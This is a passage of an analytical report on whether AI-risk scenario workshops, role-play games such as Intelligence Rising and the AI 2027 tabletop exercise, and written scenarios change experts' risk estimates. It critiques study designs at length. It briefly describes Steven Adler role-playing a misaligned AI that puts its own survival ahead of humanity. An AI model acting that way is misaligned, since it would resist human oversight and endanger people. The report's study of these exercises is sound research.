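A workshop can also introduce bias. Megan Crawford ran laboratory and field studies of scenario planning with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing them real but one-sided views of the business environment beforehand could dramatically change how they saw the future and the scenarios they developed. In an AI workshop, alarming background reading could change people's estimates before they reach the first scenario.

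Averages can hide some effects of scenarios, as they did in the freight workshops. University of Twente's *The science of success* (2018) describes an experiment that compared scenario analysis with conventional strategy tools. Scenario analysis didn't lead to more valuable or more novel options on average, but the extreme scores differed. An organiser who wants new ideas might need only one exceptional proposal, but the estimates of a group's most extreme members don't show whether the group as a whole has changed its view of a risk.

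### Plausible and probable futures

Facilitators often tell participants that a scenario only has to be plausible. A scenario is plausible if it fits what people know and each step follows sensibly from the one before. To judge how probable it is, participants have to weigh it against everything else that could happen. For example, it is plausible that a particular lottery ticket will win, because some ticket has to, but it is very improbable.

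The standard method of scenario planning, known as Intuitive Logics, depends on this distinction. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, described its eight stages:

1. The participants choose an issue, such as the effect of further waves of coronavirus.
2. They list the driving forces behind it, such as immunity from vaccines, travel and social contact.
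3. They draw diagrams of how these forces affect each other, each ending in an outcome such as the number of deaths.
4. For each diagram, they describe the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, for example a very high and a very low number of deaths.
5. They rank the diagrams by how uncertain the outcomes are and how much they matter, and keep the top two.
6. They combine the two extremes of one diagram with the two extremes of the other, which gives a grid of four futures.
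7. They add descriptive details to each future.
8. They turn each future into a story about how it came about.

Supporters of the method avoid probabilities in the fourth stage because they think probabilities tie people too closely to the past. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that judging plausibility does the same, because people judge whether a story is plausible by comparing it with what they have already seen. They tested the fourth stage on 264 people with degrees, recruited online and paid £3 each. The participants weren't experts and worked alone for about 20 minutes.

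Each participant saw diagrams for deaths from COVID-19 in England and for UK house prices, along with the current figures, which were 2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244. The researchers then asked for a high and a low value 6 months ahead for deaths and 12 months ahead for prices. Some participants had to give "probable" values, others "plausible" ones and others "surprising" ones. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values, combining the simple and complex versions of the diagrams:

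| Word in the question | Median house price | COVID-19 deaths in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

Asking for "plausible" values produced answers much closer to the "probable" ones than to the "surprising" ones. For house prices, the plausible range was wider than the probable one by a small but statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.039). For deaths, the difference could have been due to chance. A few enormous guesses probably inflated the average "surprising" answer for deaths, since in one group the answers had a mean of about 40,000 and a standard deviation of about 124,000. Diagrams with more forces and connections didn't produce wider ranges.

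Afterwards, the participants said how well 11 statements, such as "likely to happen", described the word they had been given. People in the "plausible" and "probable" groups distinguished between the two ideas, while those in the "surprising" group tended to merge them. Many people therefore seem to know that the words differ in meaning, but the difference had little effect on the numbers they gave.

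This is a problem for workshops that ask only for plausible futures. If participants take "plausible" to mean nearly "probable", they will tend to describe futures near the present, and a group whose picture of AI is a year out of date will produce outdated scenarios. A facilitator who calls a catastrophe "merely plausible" may also lead participants to think it is fairly likely. The experiment didn't test this second problem directly, because participants chose values to fit a word and never judged how likely a finished scenario was.

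Derbyshire and colleagues recommended asking for surprising outcomes instead. This would probably bring more extreme possibilities into the discussion, but organisers would learn little about what participants believe. A person who names £400,000 as a surprising house price was asked for a price she doesn't expect, so her answer doesn't show that she now thinks that price more likely.

### From freight and house prices to AI risk

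The freight experts resemble AI researchers more than any of the students do, because they knew their subject, had opinions about it before the workshop, and were thinking decades ahead. The finding that individual changes can cancel out in an average should therefore apply to AI workshops, and so should the warning that a scenario's content can determine which way judgements change. The results on investment choices are harder to apply to AI workshops.

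A port can work out roughly what a new rail link would cost. People disagree much more about what it would cost to delay an AI model or halt a training run, so a change in what an expert recommends may reveal little about her risk estimate. In the simplest case, a precaution that would prevent a disaster entirely is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the precaution. Take an expert who puts *p* at 5% and *L* at 100 units, which gives an expected loss of 5. If she thinks the precaution costs 6 units, she will oppose it. If a workshop convinces her that it costs only 4, she will support it, and her risk estimate will still be 5%.

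Feedback is another difference. Schoemaker's students could eventually compare a forecast of market share with the real figure, and the online participants could see within a year what had happened to house prices. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game with several rounds, in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one, though the exercise helped less if they had done very well with the old strategy. AI researchers get this kind of feedback about what systems can do, but not about catastrophe. The freight workshops are a closer match here, because the investments had a 30-year horizon.

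Scenario planning is hardest to apply to outcomes with probabilities near zero. According to *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some guidelines recommend choosing scenarios with roughly equal probabilities, such as 25%, 35% and 40% rather than 1%, 10% and 89%. An AI workshop that followed this rule would have to leave out any catastrophe its participants considered very unlikely, or present it alongside much likelier futures as if they were about equally probable.

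The freight researchers' confidence scale would also miss large changes in a small risk. The scale used at the port ran from a 50–50 chance to complete certainty, and one level covered 90% to 100%. If an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 1% to 9%, her confidence that there would be none would fall from 99% to 91%, and she would tick the same box both times.

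## Workshops and role-play exercises with AI specialists

The freight experts answered the same questions before and after working with scenarios, but none of those questions concerned AI. Searches of preprints and the wider web found no study comparing the risk estimates of AI researchers or forecasters who attended a scenario workshop with those of a similar group who did not. Somebody may have run such a study without publishing it. For now, the evidence consists mostly of what organisers and participants wrote after their workshops.

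Two studies come fairly close to testing whether workshops change experts' judgements about AI risk. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) compares different ways of running a workshop in which people think through the effects of an AI system. The researchers used the website Prolific to recruit a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Before and after each workshop, participants rated their anxiety, their sense of control and their confidence in carrying out a risk assessment, among other things. But the study had no comparison group that didn't attend a workshop, and the ratings weren't probabilities.

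In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts gave probabilities during a two-hour online workshop about five cybersecurity challenges. For each challenge, they had seven and a half minutes to read the materials and write down an estimate, five minutes to look at each other's estimates and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to revise. News is less likely to affect revisions made within minutes than answers to questionnaires sent weeks apart. However, both groups of experts followed the same process, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of a little more time to think. An expert who went from 20% to 30% might have been persuaded by a good argument, or might have moved towards the 35% that everyone else had written. The experts were also analysing technical tasks, not a scenario about the future.

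The other study that nearly qualifies, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a single audience at a talk.

### How a game of Intelligence Rising runs

The best-documented scenario workshop on AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-play game that Avin helped to create. According to the *Intelligence Rising* web page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the idea came from a 2017 visit to Oxford, where Avin joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well". In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described an early version that they had tested at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants.

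In the later version, players form four teams. Two run governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two run technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A session lasts about four hours and covers 10 to 14 years, with each turn standing for two years. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The teams talk to each other and make deals.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a spying operation. It also divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart that shows which advances depend on which. Teams can keep their actions or their research secret.
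3. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and often rolls dice.
4. The facilitator describes what happened, including any harm from new AI products. Harms that nobody deals with tend to lower a shared score for global stability.

"Radically transformative AI", at the top of the technology chart, would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one on the last turn, each rolls, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly.

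CSER says the game is meant to teach players about AI governance, to study how they think about it, and to make this kind of AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. The experiment on house prices and COVID-19 deaths gives some reason to doubt that players would clearly distinguish "plausible" from "probable" when giving numerical estimates.

### Who played, and what the facilitators wrote down

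*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups that had arranged to play, including four at AI companies, seven at think tanks or charities and seven on university courses. These smaller games usually had 8 to 12 players, so the total was probably between 400 and 750 people.

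Many of them knew the field, but only a minority of the games had a majority of working specialists:

| Players | Games |
|---|---|
| More than half worked in AI development or governance | at least 10 |
| More than half were training to do so | 15 more |
| At least a couple were working or training in these fields | 14 more |
| Few or none | up to 4 |

The games in the first row bear most directly on whether workshops change experts' judgements. But the facilitators pooled their lessons from all 43 games, so any effect on working specialists can't be separated from the effect on students and insurers.

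The data were the memories of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had also helped to create the game. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about the group, the main events and how strongly themes such as espionage had featured, but they did this for 17 of the 43 games. They had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games, but for many games they must have relied on memory alone. The form did not cover what the players believed.

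Alexander Saeri, who also led the Delphi study and had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then wrote separate lists of answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns of play and changes in their own views. Saeri led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups and agreed on labels. This was more careful than asking them what they remembered. But the facilitators acknowledged that they had been sharing lessons about the game for years, so their memories were not independent.

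### What happened in the games

Facilitators are fairly good witnesses to how people played, since they had to decide the outcome of every action. They reported that technology companies almost always raced each other when research was public, and that governments usually responded to harms after they had occurred. Players often stole AI systems or research secrets. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI. Players in a few games agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

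Facilitators explicitly offered nearly every team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players came from backgrounds in which people worry about AI safety, so the result might reasonably surprise an expert who had assumed that careful people would stop in time. She could learn something from watching such people carry on, or from doing so herself.

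How much she should learn from the game is less clear. It ends soon after deployment, so a team that waits may never get another turn, whereas a real company that waits a month would still be in business afterwards. Players who lose a dice roll also suffer no real harm. Both differences make gambling more attractive in the game than in real life, although a real company would have billions of dollars to gain from going first, which the players didn't.

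The rules produced some of the other patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which largely explains why governments fell behind in most games. They also found that China nationalised its AI companies more easily than the United States did. But when the American team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators made it pass extra tests that represented opposition in Congress or legal challenges. These tests may model American politics well, but they built the designers' belief into the game. A player who leaves believing that nationalisation is harder in the United States has learned this from the designers, much as she would from a lecture.

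Another assumption was the pace of progress. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. The faster pace also kept world politics recognisable, since less time would pass before the end of the game. When the designers wrote about the 43 games, they had found this pace "surprisingly more accurate" than they had intended. Someone who played in 2020 and took the game's pace as a forecast would have been more accurate than someone who relied on the designers' median estimates.

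This counts in the game's favour, but it was luck, because the designers had chosen the pace for its effect on players. Players could not have learned during the four hours whether the pace was right. If AI progress had stalled in 2021, they would have remembered the exercise just as vividly but come away with a worse forecast.

### What the players may have learned

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that they had observed that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible". They also reported that playing had made it normal to talk about transformative AI in professional settings where the subject might otherwise have seemed too speculative. By their account, players became humbler about their plans after watching other teams wreck them, and learned how much cybersecurity and computing power matter.

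None of these claims is about risk estimates, and calling something possible doesn't indicate how often it happens. The closest is that players tended to arrive with some confidence about how AI would progress and came to appreciate how uncertain it was. If so, the game could raise or lower their estimates. Suppose one player puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 90%. The game makes both less certain, and they leave at 10% and 70%. Their average has fallen from 45.5% to 40%, even though the first player's estimate has risen tenfold.

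The facilitators also noticed that players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophes later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took this as a sign that the game broadens people's view of the risks. It may, but players' concerns may also have changed because the imaginary AI becomes far more powerful as the game goes on. A player in charge of China in 2034, with a rival about to deploy a system that could end her government, has good reason to worry about catastrophe, but she may go back to worrying about privacy once the game is over.

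Players often objected to scenarios in which a single company became rich enough to take control of the world's future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discussed this objection under common misconceptions and compared such a company to the East India Company in the 1700s, but they allowed that the players might have judged the market realistically. Learning is hard to measure fairly this way. If coming to agree with the designers counts as learning and resisting counts as a blind spot, the game will appear to teach well whatever the players conclude.

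Gruetzemacher and colleagues described their remarks about players as "facilitator impressions" from conversations during and just after the games, and said that other researchers were studying players with surveys and interviews. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), refers to this work as a forthcoming study by Mani and colleagues. CSER also says that players answer surveys before and after the game and that publications based on the evaluations will appear shortly. No survey results seem to have been published yet. They would be the most useful evidence so far on Intelligence Rising, especially if players were asked for probabilities.

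The facilitators' reports about their own views are more direct evidence. They are also specialists, and probably few people have had more exposure to the game. Avin ran 20 of the 43 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together. They said they had become significantly more concerned about an AI race, and especially about a war over AI. They had also become more accepting of China "winning" the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy, because they came to see losing the race as much better than a global catastrophe. They went back and forth between optimism and pessimism about whether things would turn out well for humanity.

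These three became more worried about one route to disaster but less worried about an outcome that many Western officials want to avoid. The release of ChatGPT, several years of rapid progress and their own work on AI outside the game may also have changed their views. They wrote that the game or their other research had made them think about the possibility of runaway progress, but they didn't say how much each contributed.

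### RAND's exercises and the AI 2027 game

RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop scenario analysis in the 1960s, has been running exercises on advanced AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes games from 2025 and 2026 in which players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to discuss a crisis before the president decides. The games belong to a "Day After" series, in which artificial general intelligence has arrived and the officials have to respond. One report is about a robot insurgency.

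RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) covers three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 participants. The officials faced AI-enabled cyberattacks and a troublesome AI model from a developer that their own government had publicly supported and funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the influence it had in the first turn.

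Six issues dominated the discussions. The officials argued about when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a problem for technicians. They discussed how to manage the risk of a model whose capabilities nobody can reliably evaluate. They also saw that acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had failed to supervise it, and accepting the political and economic consequences.

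An official might well leave such a session with a different risk estimate. If she had assumed that her government would quickly shut down a dangerous model, she may now doubt it and think a disaster more likely. Or her ministry may write a plan for this exact problem and make a disaster less likely. A list of the issues that officials discussed doesn't show which of these happened. The participants were also experts in running a government, so the exercises are only indirect evidence about how workshops affect AI researchers and forecasters.

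The exercise built around *AI 2027* has drawn more people who work in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one of them disastrous. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the team had run its tabletop exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers. The organisers have also updated the premise. According to a Montréal group's invitation, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the exercise now starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee.

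The AI researcher Steven Adler played in an earlier session and titled his account in *Clear-Eyed AI* "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk" (Adler, 2025). About a dozen people took part, with a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice decided its values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity.

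Adler wrote that the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want. Most people who think about AI risk have never had to plan from that position. A player would find this perspective hard to get from reading, and it could change how they think about AI risk without changing how large they think the risk is.

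He also went in believing that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so he didn't need persuading that there was a problem. The exercise assumed the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, so playing it gave him no evidence about whether that pace was likely. He pointed out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, so if the humans in the room had beaten him, that would have been weak evidence that they could beat a real one.

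Writing a scenario can also change people's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander listed things he had "updated on" after working on the scenario. For example, he had come to expect that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism, partly because AI systems were improving especially quickly at coding, which other people can check.

However, Alexander's experience is a poor guide to what an afternoon's workshop would do. The *AI 2027* team also produced separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, security and the goals that AI systems might develop, and Alexander thought these supplements turned the scenario from a cool story into a serious contribution to the debate. He may well have changed his mind because of this research. If so, the story mattered mainly because writing it forced the team to do the research, which most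 workshop participants don't have time for.

### Why personal accounts don't add up to an average

Adler's and Alexander's accounts are still evidence. If both men are right about themselves, at least two people who already knew a lot about AI came to see something differently after working with a scenario. This counts against the view that workshops can't affect specialists because they already know the arguments. The accounts also suggest that researchers should ask participants about the order in which they expect dangers to arrive, and not only about extinction.

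A participant who says a workshop changed her mind is guessing what she would have believed without it. Surveys in which people rate how much their own views changed have the same weakness.

Even accurate accounts of a game can mislead readers about its average effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people play a game that raises the risk estimates of 30 of them by ten percentage points, lowers those of another 30 by ten points and leaves the other 140 unchanged. The average effect is zero. People who become more worried have some reason to warn others, while people who become less worried may not think the change is worth a blog post. If one in ten of the first group and one in thirty of the second write about it, the public will read four accurate accounts, three of them by people who became more worried.

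Facilitators see more players than any essayist does. The three who reported on Intelligence Rising watched hundreds of players and would probably have noticed if nobody had ever reacted, so their report makes it unlikely that the game has no effect on anyone. They are much less able to judge the average size of the effect, because in the discussion after a game, two players who say it shook them are easier to remember than eight who say little. The facilitators also mostly could not observe players a month later, and they never met the people who decided not to come.

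The facilitators also had reasons to see success. They designed the game to make the risks feel more plausible, ran it, and then wrote the paper about it. They received a fixed fee for some games, though about half were unpaid and they often waived the fee for the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclosed all of this, and added that facilitators had recruited new facilitators through their professional networks and that the three of them were similar in age, gender and academic background. There is no sign of dishonesty, but even honest people who have spent years on a game will more easily notice the players it worked on.

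The players of Intelligence Rising took part willingly, so even perfect measurements of its effect on them might not apply to other AI researchers. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth and clustered around people already interested in AI risk. Players also tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and to live in Europe or North America. The game might affect them less than other AI researchers because they had already heard the main arguments. It might also affect them more, because someone who volunteers to spend an afternoon role-playing a war over AI is probably open to changing her mind. A sceptical machine learning researcher whose manager told her to attend could react quite differently from these volunteers.

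### Forecasts made inside a scenario

Some workshops ask participants for numerical forecasts. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held one with about 20 participants, but each question received only five or six forecasts.

With so few forecasts, one person can change the result by answering or not. Suppose six people put the chance of some AI disaster at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their average is about 11%. If the last person is in the other room and doesn't answer, the average of the other five is 5%. The median is 5% in both cases, which is a good reason to report it, but with five or six people the median can also jump when one of them changes her mind. Organisers comparing one question with the next would find it hard to tell whether the answers differed because of the futures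 or because different people answered.

A larger group would fix this problem, but it wouldn't turn a conditional forecast into a measure of what the workshop did to people. Write *S* for a scenario and *C* for a catastrophe. A person's overall probability of catastrophe should be

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*S*) × *P*(*C* given *S*) + *P*(not *S*) × *P*(*C* given not *S*).

An expert might give the scenario a 10% chance of coming true, and think a catastrophe is 40% likely if it does and 5% likely if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%. If the organisers ask for her overall estimate in the morning and then, after two hours inside the scenario, ask how likely a catastrophe is "in this world", they will record 8.5% and 40%. The workshop would seem to have made her almost five times as worried, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

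A workshop could also change her mind in ways that the question about the scenario would get wrong or miss. Here are some of the possibilities:

| What changes | Chance of the scenario | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% |
| She thinks the scenario is likelier | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| She thinks the scenario is more dangerous | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
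| She thinks it is likelier but less dangerous | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| She notices a weakness that also matters in other futures | 10% | 40% | 8% | 11.2% |

In the second and last rows, her overall estimate rises by about a third or more, but her forecast conditional on the scenario stays at 40%. In the fourth row, the conditional forecast halves while her overall estimate hardly moves. So the organisers can't work out how the workshop changed her overall estimate from the conditional forecast alone, even if they ask for it both before and after, and they have to ask about the actual world too.

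The two sets of estimates in the Delphi study were also conditional forecasts. An expert who agreed with Saeri and colleagues' panel about dangerous AI capabilities would put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them. If she thought these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, her overall estimate would be about 17%. If she then played one of RAND's European exercises, watched officials hesitate to act against a company their government had funded, and decided that new safeguards had only a 20% chance of being adopted, her overall estimate would rise to almost 20%. She would still give the same two answers if Saeri's team surveyed her again.

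Conditional forecasts are useful for other purposes. A government that wants to know whether safeguards are worth paying for should ask for the pair of figures in the Delphi study. Scenario writers also have to assume that each event happens so they can work out what comes next. Lifland and Charlie Griffin ran a scenario-forecasting workshop in 2024, a year before *AI 2027* appeared. Workshops like this can produce careful accounts of how one event might lead to another, but the probabilities participants use apply only within the scenario until someone estimates how likely the scenario itself is.

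The 2026 SCRIPTS workshop had separate utopian, dystopian and ambivalent groups. If a dystopian group describes a terrible future, that isn't evidence that its members are pessimistic, because the organisers asked them for one. Organisers could turn this division into an experiment by assigning people to the groups at random and asking everyone, at the end, for their estimates about the actual world. Suppose the dystopian group then averaged 15%, the ambivalent group 12% and the utopian group 9%. The six-point gap between the dystopian and utopian groups would be an estimate of how much the content of a scenario matters. To find out whether dystopias raise estimates or utopias lower them, the organisers would also need estimates from people who had attended none of the groups.

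## Randomised tests of written scenarios

Researchers can randomise a written scenario much more easily than a workshop. They put several texts into an online survey, the software randomly assigns one to each participant, and nobody has to miss an event to form a comparison group. Participants don't discuss the scenario or role-play, so these experiments test only some of what happens in a workshop. But the students in Carroll's experiment judged an election result more likely after only imagining it, so a vivid text might change estimates by itself.

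Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read the texts, both in traits the researchers measured, such as age or job, and in traits they never considered, such as how readily someone takes bad news seriously. Because the groups also answer the same questions over the same weeks, any later difference between them comes from the texts or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get bigger.

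### Field's experiment with AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to such a test on AI experts. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, spent a few minutes reading a passage, and rated the same statements again.

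The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. One, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the fear that AI systems will pursue goals that people don't share. Another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid scenario set in the near future, and was the only passage of the kind this report examines. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about a trick that could block malicious uses of AI. It didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

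After reading, the experts agreed slightly less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Field concluded that the data were too weak to show that any of the texts had an effect. The charts for each text show only minor changes, and the experts reacted to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the WIRED article.

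Field suggested that experts hold robust worldviews and may get defensive when a text challenges them. That could be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading. Field doesn't give the size of each group, but an equal split would put about 22 people in each. If individual changes on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two groups' average changes would have a margin of error of about half a point.

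An experiment of that size could miss an effect that would be large for a few minutes' reading. If three in ten of Aschenbrenner's readers moved one step towards concern and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.3 points, well inside the margin of error. Before the experiment, academics rated the "overstated" statement 3.27 on average and safety researchers rated it 1.57, so 0.3 points is more than a sixth of the gap between them. On the same assumption, Field would probably have detected the effect if the scenario had moved its readers a full point further than the WIRED article moved theirs. The result is therefore some evidence against very large effects, but little evidence about moderate ones.

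The people who left partway through are also a problem, because random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the text doesn't influence who stays. If six sceptics started Aschenbrenner's scenario, got annoyed and closed the survey, the remaining readers would look more worried than the WIRED group even if the text had changed nobody's mind. Field could reduce this problem by comparing each person's two ratings. But if the sceptics who left had become more sceptical, the text would still look more persuasive than it was, because their second ratings would be missing.

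The 10% response rate limits who the results apply to. Field acknowledged that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. As with the volunteers who played Intelligence Rising, it is hard to guess whether everyone else would have reacted more or less strongly. The response rate doesn't bias the comparison between the texts, because the software assigned texts only to people who had already agreed to take part.

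### What agreement ratings can miss

Even a much larger version of Field's experiment would not show whether the experts' risk estimates had changed. A researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and think the risks are overstated because she often hears people say 50%. If a scenario quadrupled her estimate to 4%, she would still think that people who say 50% are exaggerating, so she would give the same rating both times.

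Her rating could even move the wrong way. An alarming scenario gives her a fresh example of what she considers exaggeration, so she may agree more strongly that people overstate the risks even if her own estimate stays the same or rises. At least some of Field's participants seem to have found their reading exaggerated. Asked what was implausible or problematic about it, one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph. Of the four texts, the experts found Russell's the most plausible and convincing.

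Before reading anything, 77% of the experts already agreed with the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so agreement had limited room to rise. An expert could also raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 20% and reasonably agree with the statement both times, since even a small chance is enough to be concerned about.

Field's survey also illustrates why random assignment is useful. Experts who knew little about AI safety research tended to worry less. Of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 41% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field suggested that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read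 about AI safety, and that alone could produce the gap. The reading experiment avoids this problem because the experts didn't choose their texts, and it gave no clear sign that Russell's summary of the arguments made them more concerned.

### A pilot experiment that asked for probabilities

Participants in a small online experiment did estimate probabilities, but of cooperation rather than harm. The 42 participants came from the chat channel of a community that often discusses AI risk. The researcher considered them well informed, but they weren't necessarily AI researchers or practised forecasters.

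About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being the president of the United States in a crisis. In the story, a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China intends to hand it control of the country's systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. The participants had to decide whether to authorise it, and 38% did, which would be 8 people out of 21. Both groups then estimated the chance that China and the United States would do each of four things in the next 100 years:

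| Event | No scenario | After the crisis scenario | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% | +9 |
| Allow inspections of each other's AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% | +5 |
| Robustly pause AI development together | 13% | 19% | +6 |
| Move most AI research into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% | +7 |

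The people who had considered the crisis gave higher answers on average for each of the four events. A test combining the four differences gave *p* = 0.040, meaning that if the scenario had no effect, chance would produce a combined result at least this strong about 4% of the time.

Each of these differences is very uncertain. The researcher didn't report how much individual answers varied, but a standard deviation of 25 percentage points wouldn't be surprising for the first question. With 21 people in each group, the nine-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 24.

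Combining the questions is a sensible way to get more out of a small sample, and it prevents a researcher from testing four outcomes and reporting only the best one. But the same 42 people answered all four questions, and someone who is optimistic about diplomacy will tend to give high answers to every one of them. If a few more optimists happened to land in the scenario group, all four averages would rise together. Suppose that each difference is one standard error from zero and that any two of the answers have a correlation of *r*. A simple combined test then gives

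*z* = 4 / √(4 + 12*r*).

If the answers are unrelated, *r* is 0 and *z* is 2, giving a *p*-value of about 0.046, close to the reported 0.040. If *r* is 0.6, *z* falls to about 1.2 and the *p*-value rises to about 0.23. The researcher called the test simple and didn't say whether it allowed for correlated answers, so the reported *p*-value may make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The researcher tentatively concluded that even well-informed people may be neglecting the global security side of AI. The data don't establish this, because higher estimates after a scenario would show neglect only if they were more accurate than the old ones. Tetlock's experts raised their estimates for every outcome and became less accurate. That error can't be detected from the totals here, because the four events could all happen. The researcher also described the experiment as a small pilot that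 needed more robust successors, which is a fair description of how much weight it can bear.

Surprisingly, a story about the brink of war made cooperation seem more likely. The participants may have reasoned that a frightening crisis would push the two governments to negotiate, as crises sometimes do, and that a century leaves plenty of time for that. Or a few minutes of thinking about the two countries may have made everything involving them seem more likely. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would have had to ask about the chance of war as well. If estimates of that had also risen, an organiser who asked only one of the two questions would have called the scenario reassuring or alarming depending on which one they chose.

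### How the answer depends on the comparison group

In the pilot experiment, the comparison group answered the questions without reading anything first. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effect of just thinking about the United States and China, and a story about a friendly summit might have produced the same result. Field's comparison group read about AI misuse and a possible defence against it, which could have worried some experts and reassured others.

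Let *W* and *N*, which earlier stood for one person's estimates with and without a workshop, now be group averages with and without the scenario, and let *C* be the average after the comparison activity. The experiment estimates

*W* − *C* = (*W* − *N*) − (*C* − *N*).

If the comparison activity has no effect of its own, the last bracket is zero and the experiment measures what the scenario did. Otherwise the answer changes. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which people who do nothing give an AI catastrophe an average chance of 10%, and people who read a scenario about one give it 14%:

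| What the comparison group does | Its average estimate | Apparent effect of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | +4 points |
| Reads about AI-enabled fraud | 13% | +1 point |
| Reads about a promising safety technique | 8% | +6 points |
| Reads a different scenario about an AI catastrophe | 14% | 0 points |

All four results are correct. The first measures the scenario's effect on people who would otherwise have read nothing, and the last measures whether this scenario has a larger effect than another one. Reporting the size of an effect without the comparison is close to useless.

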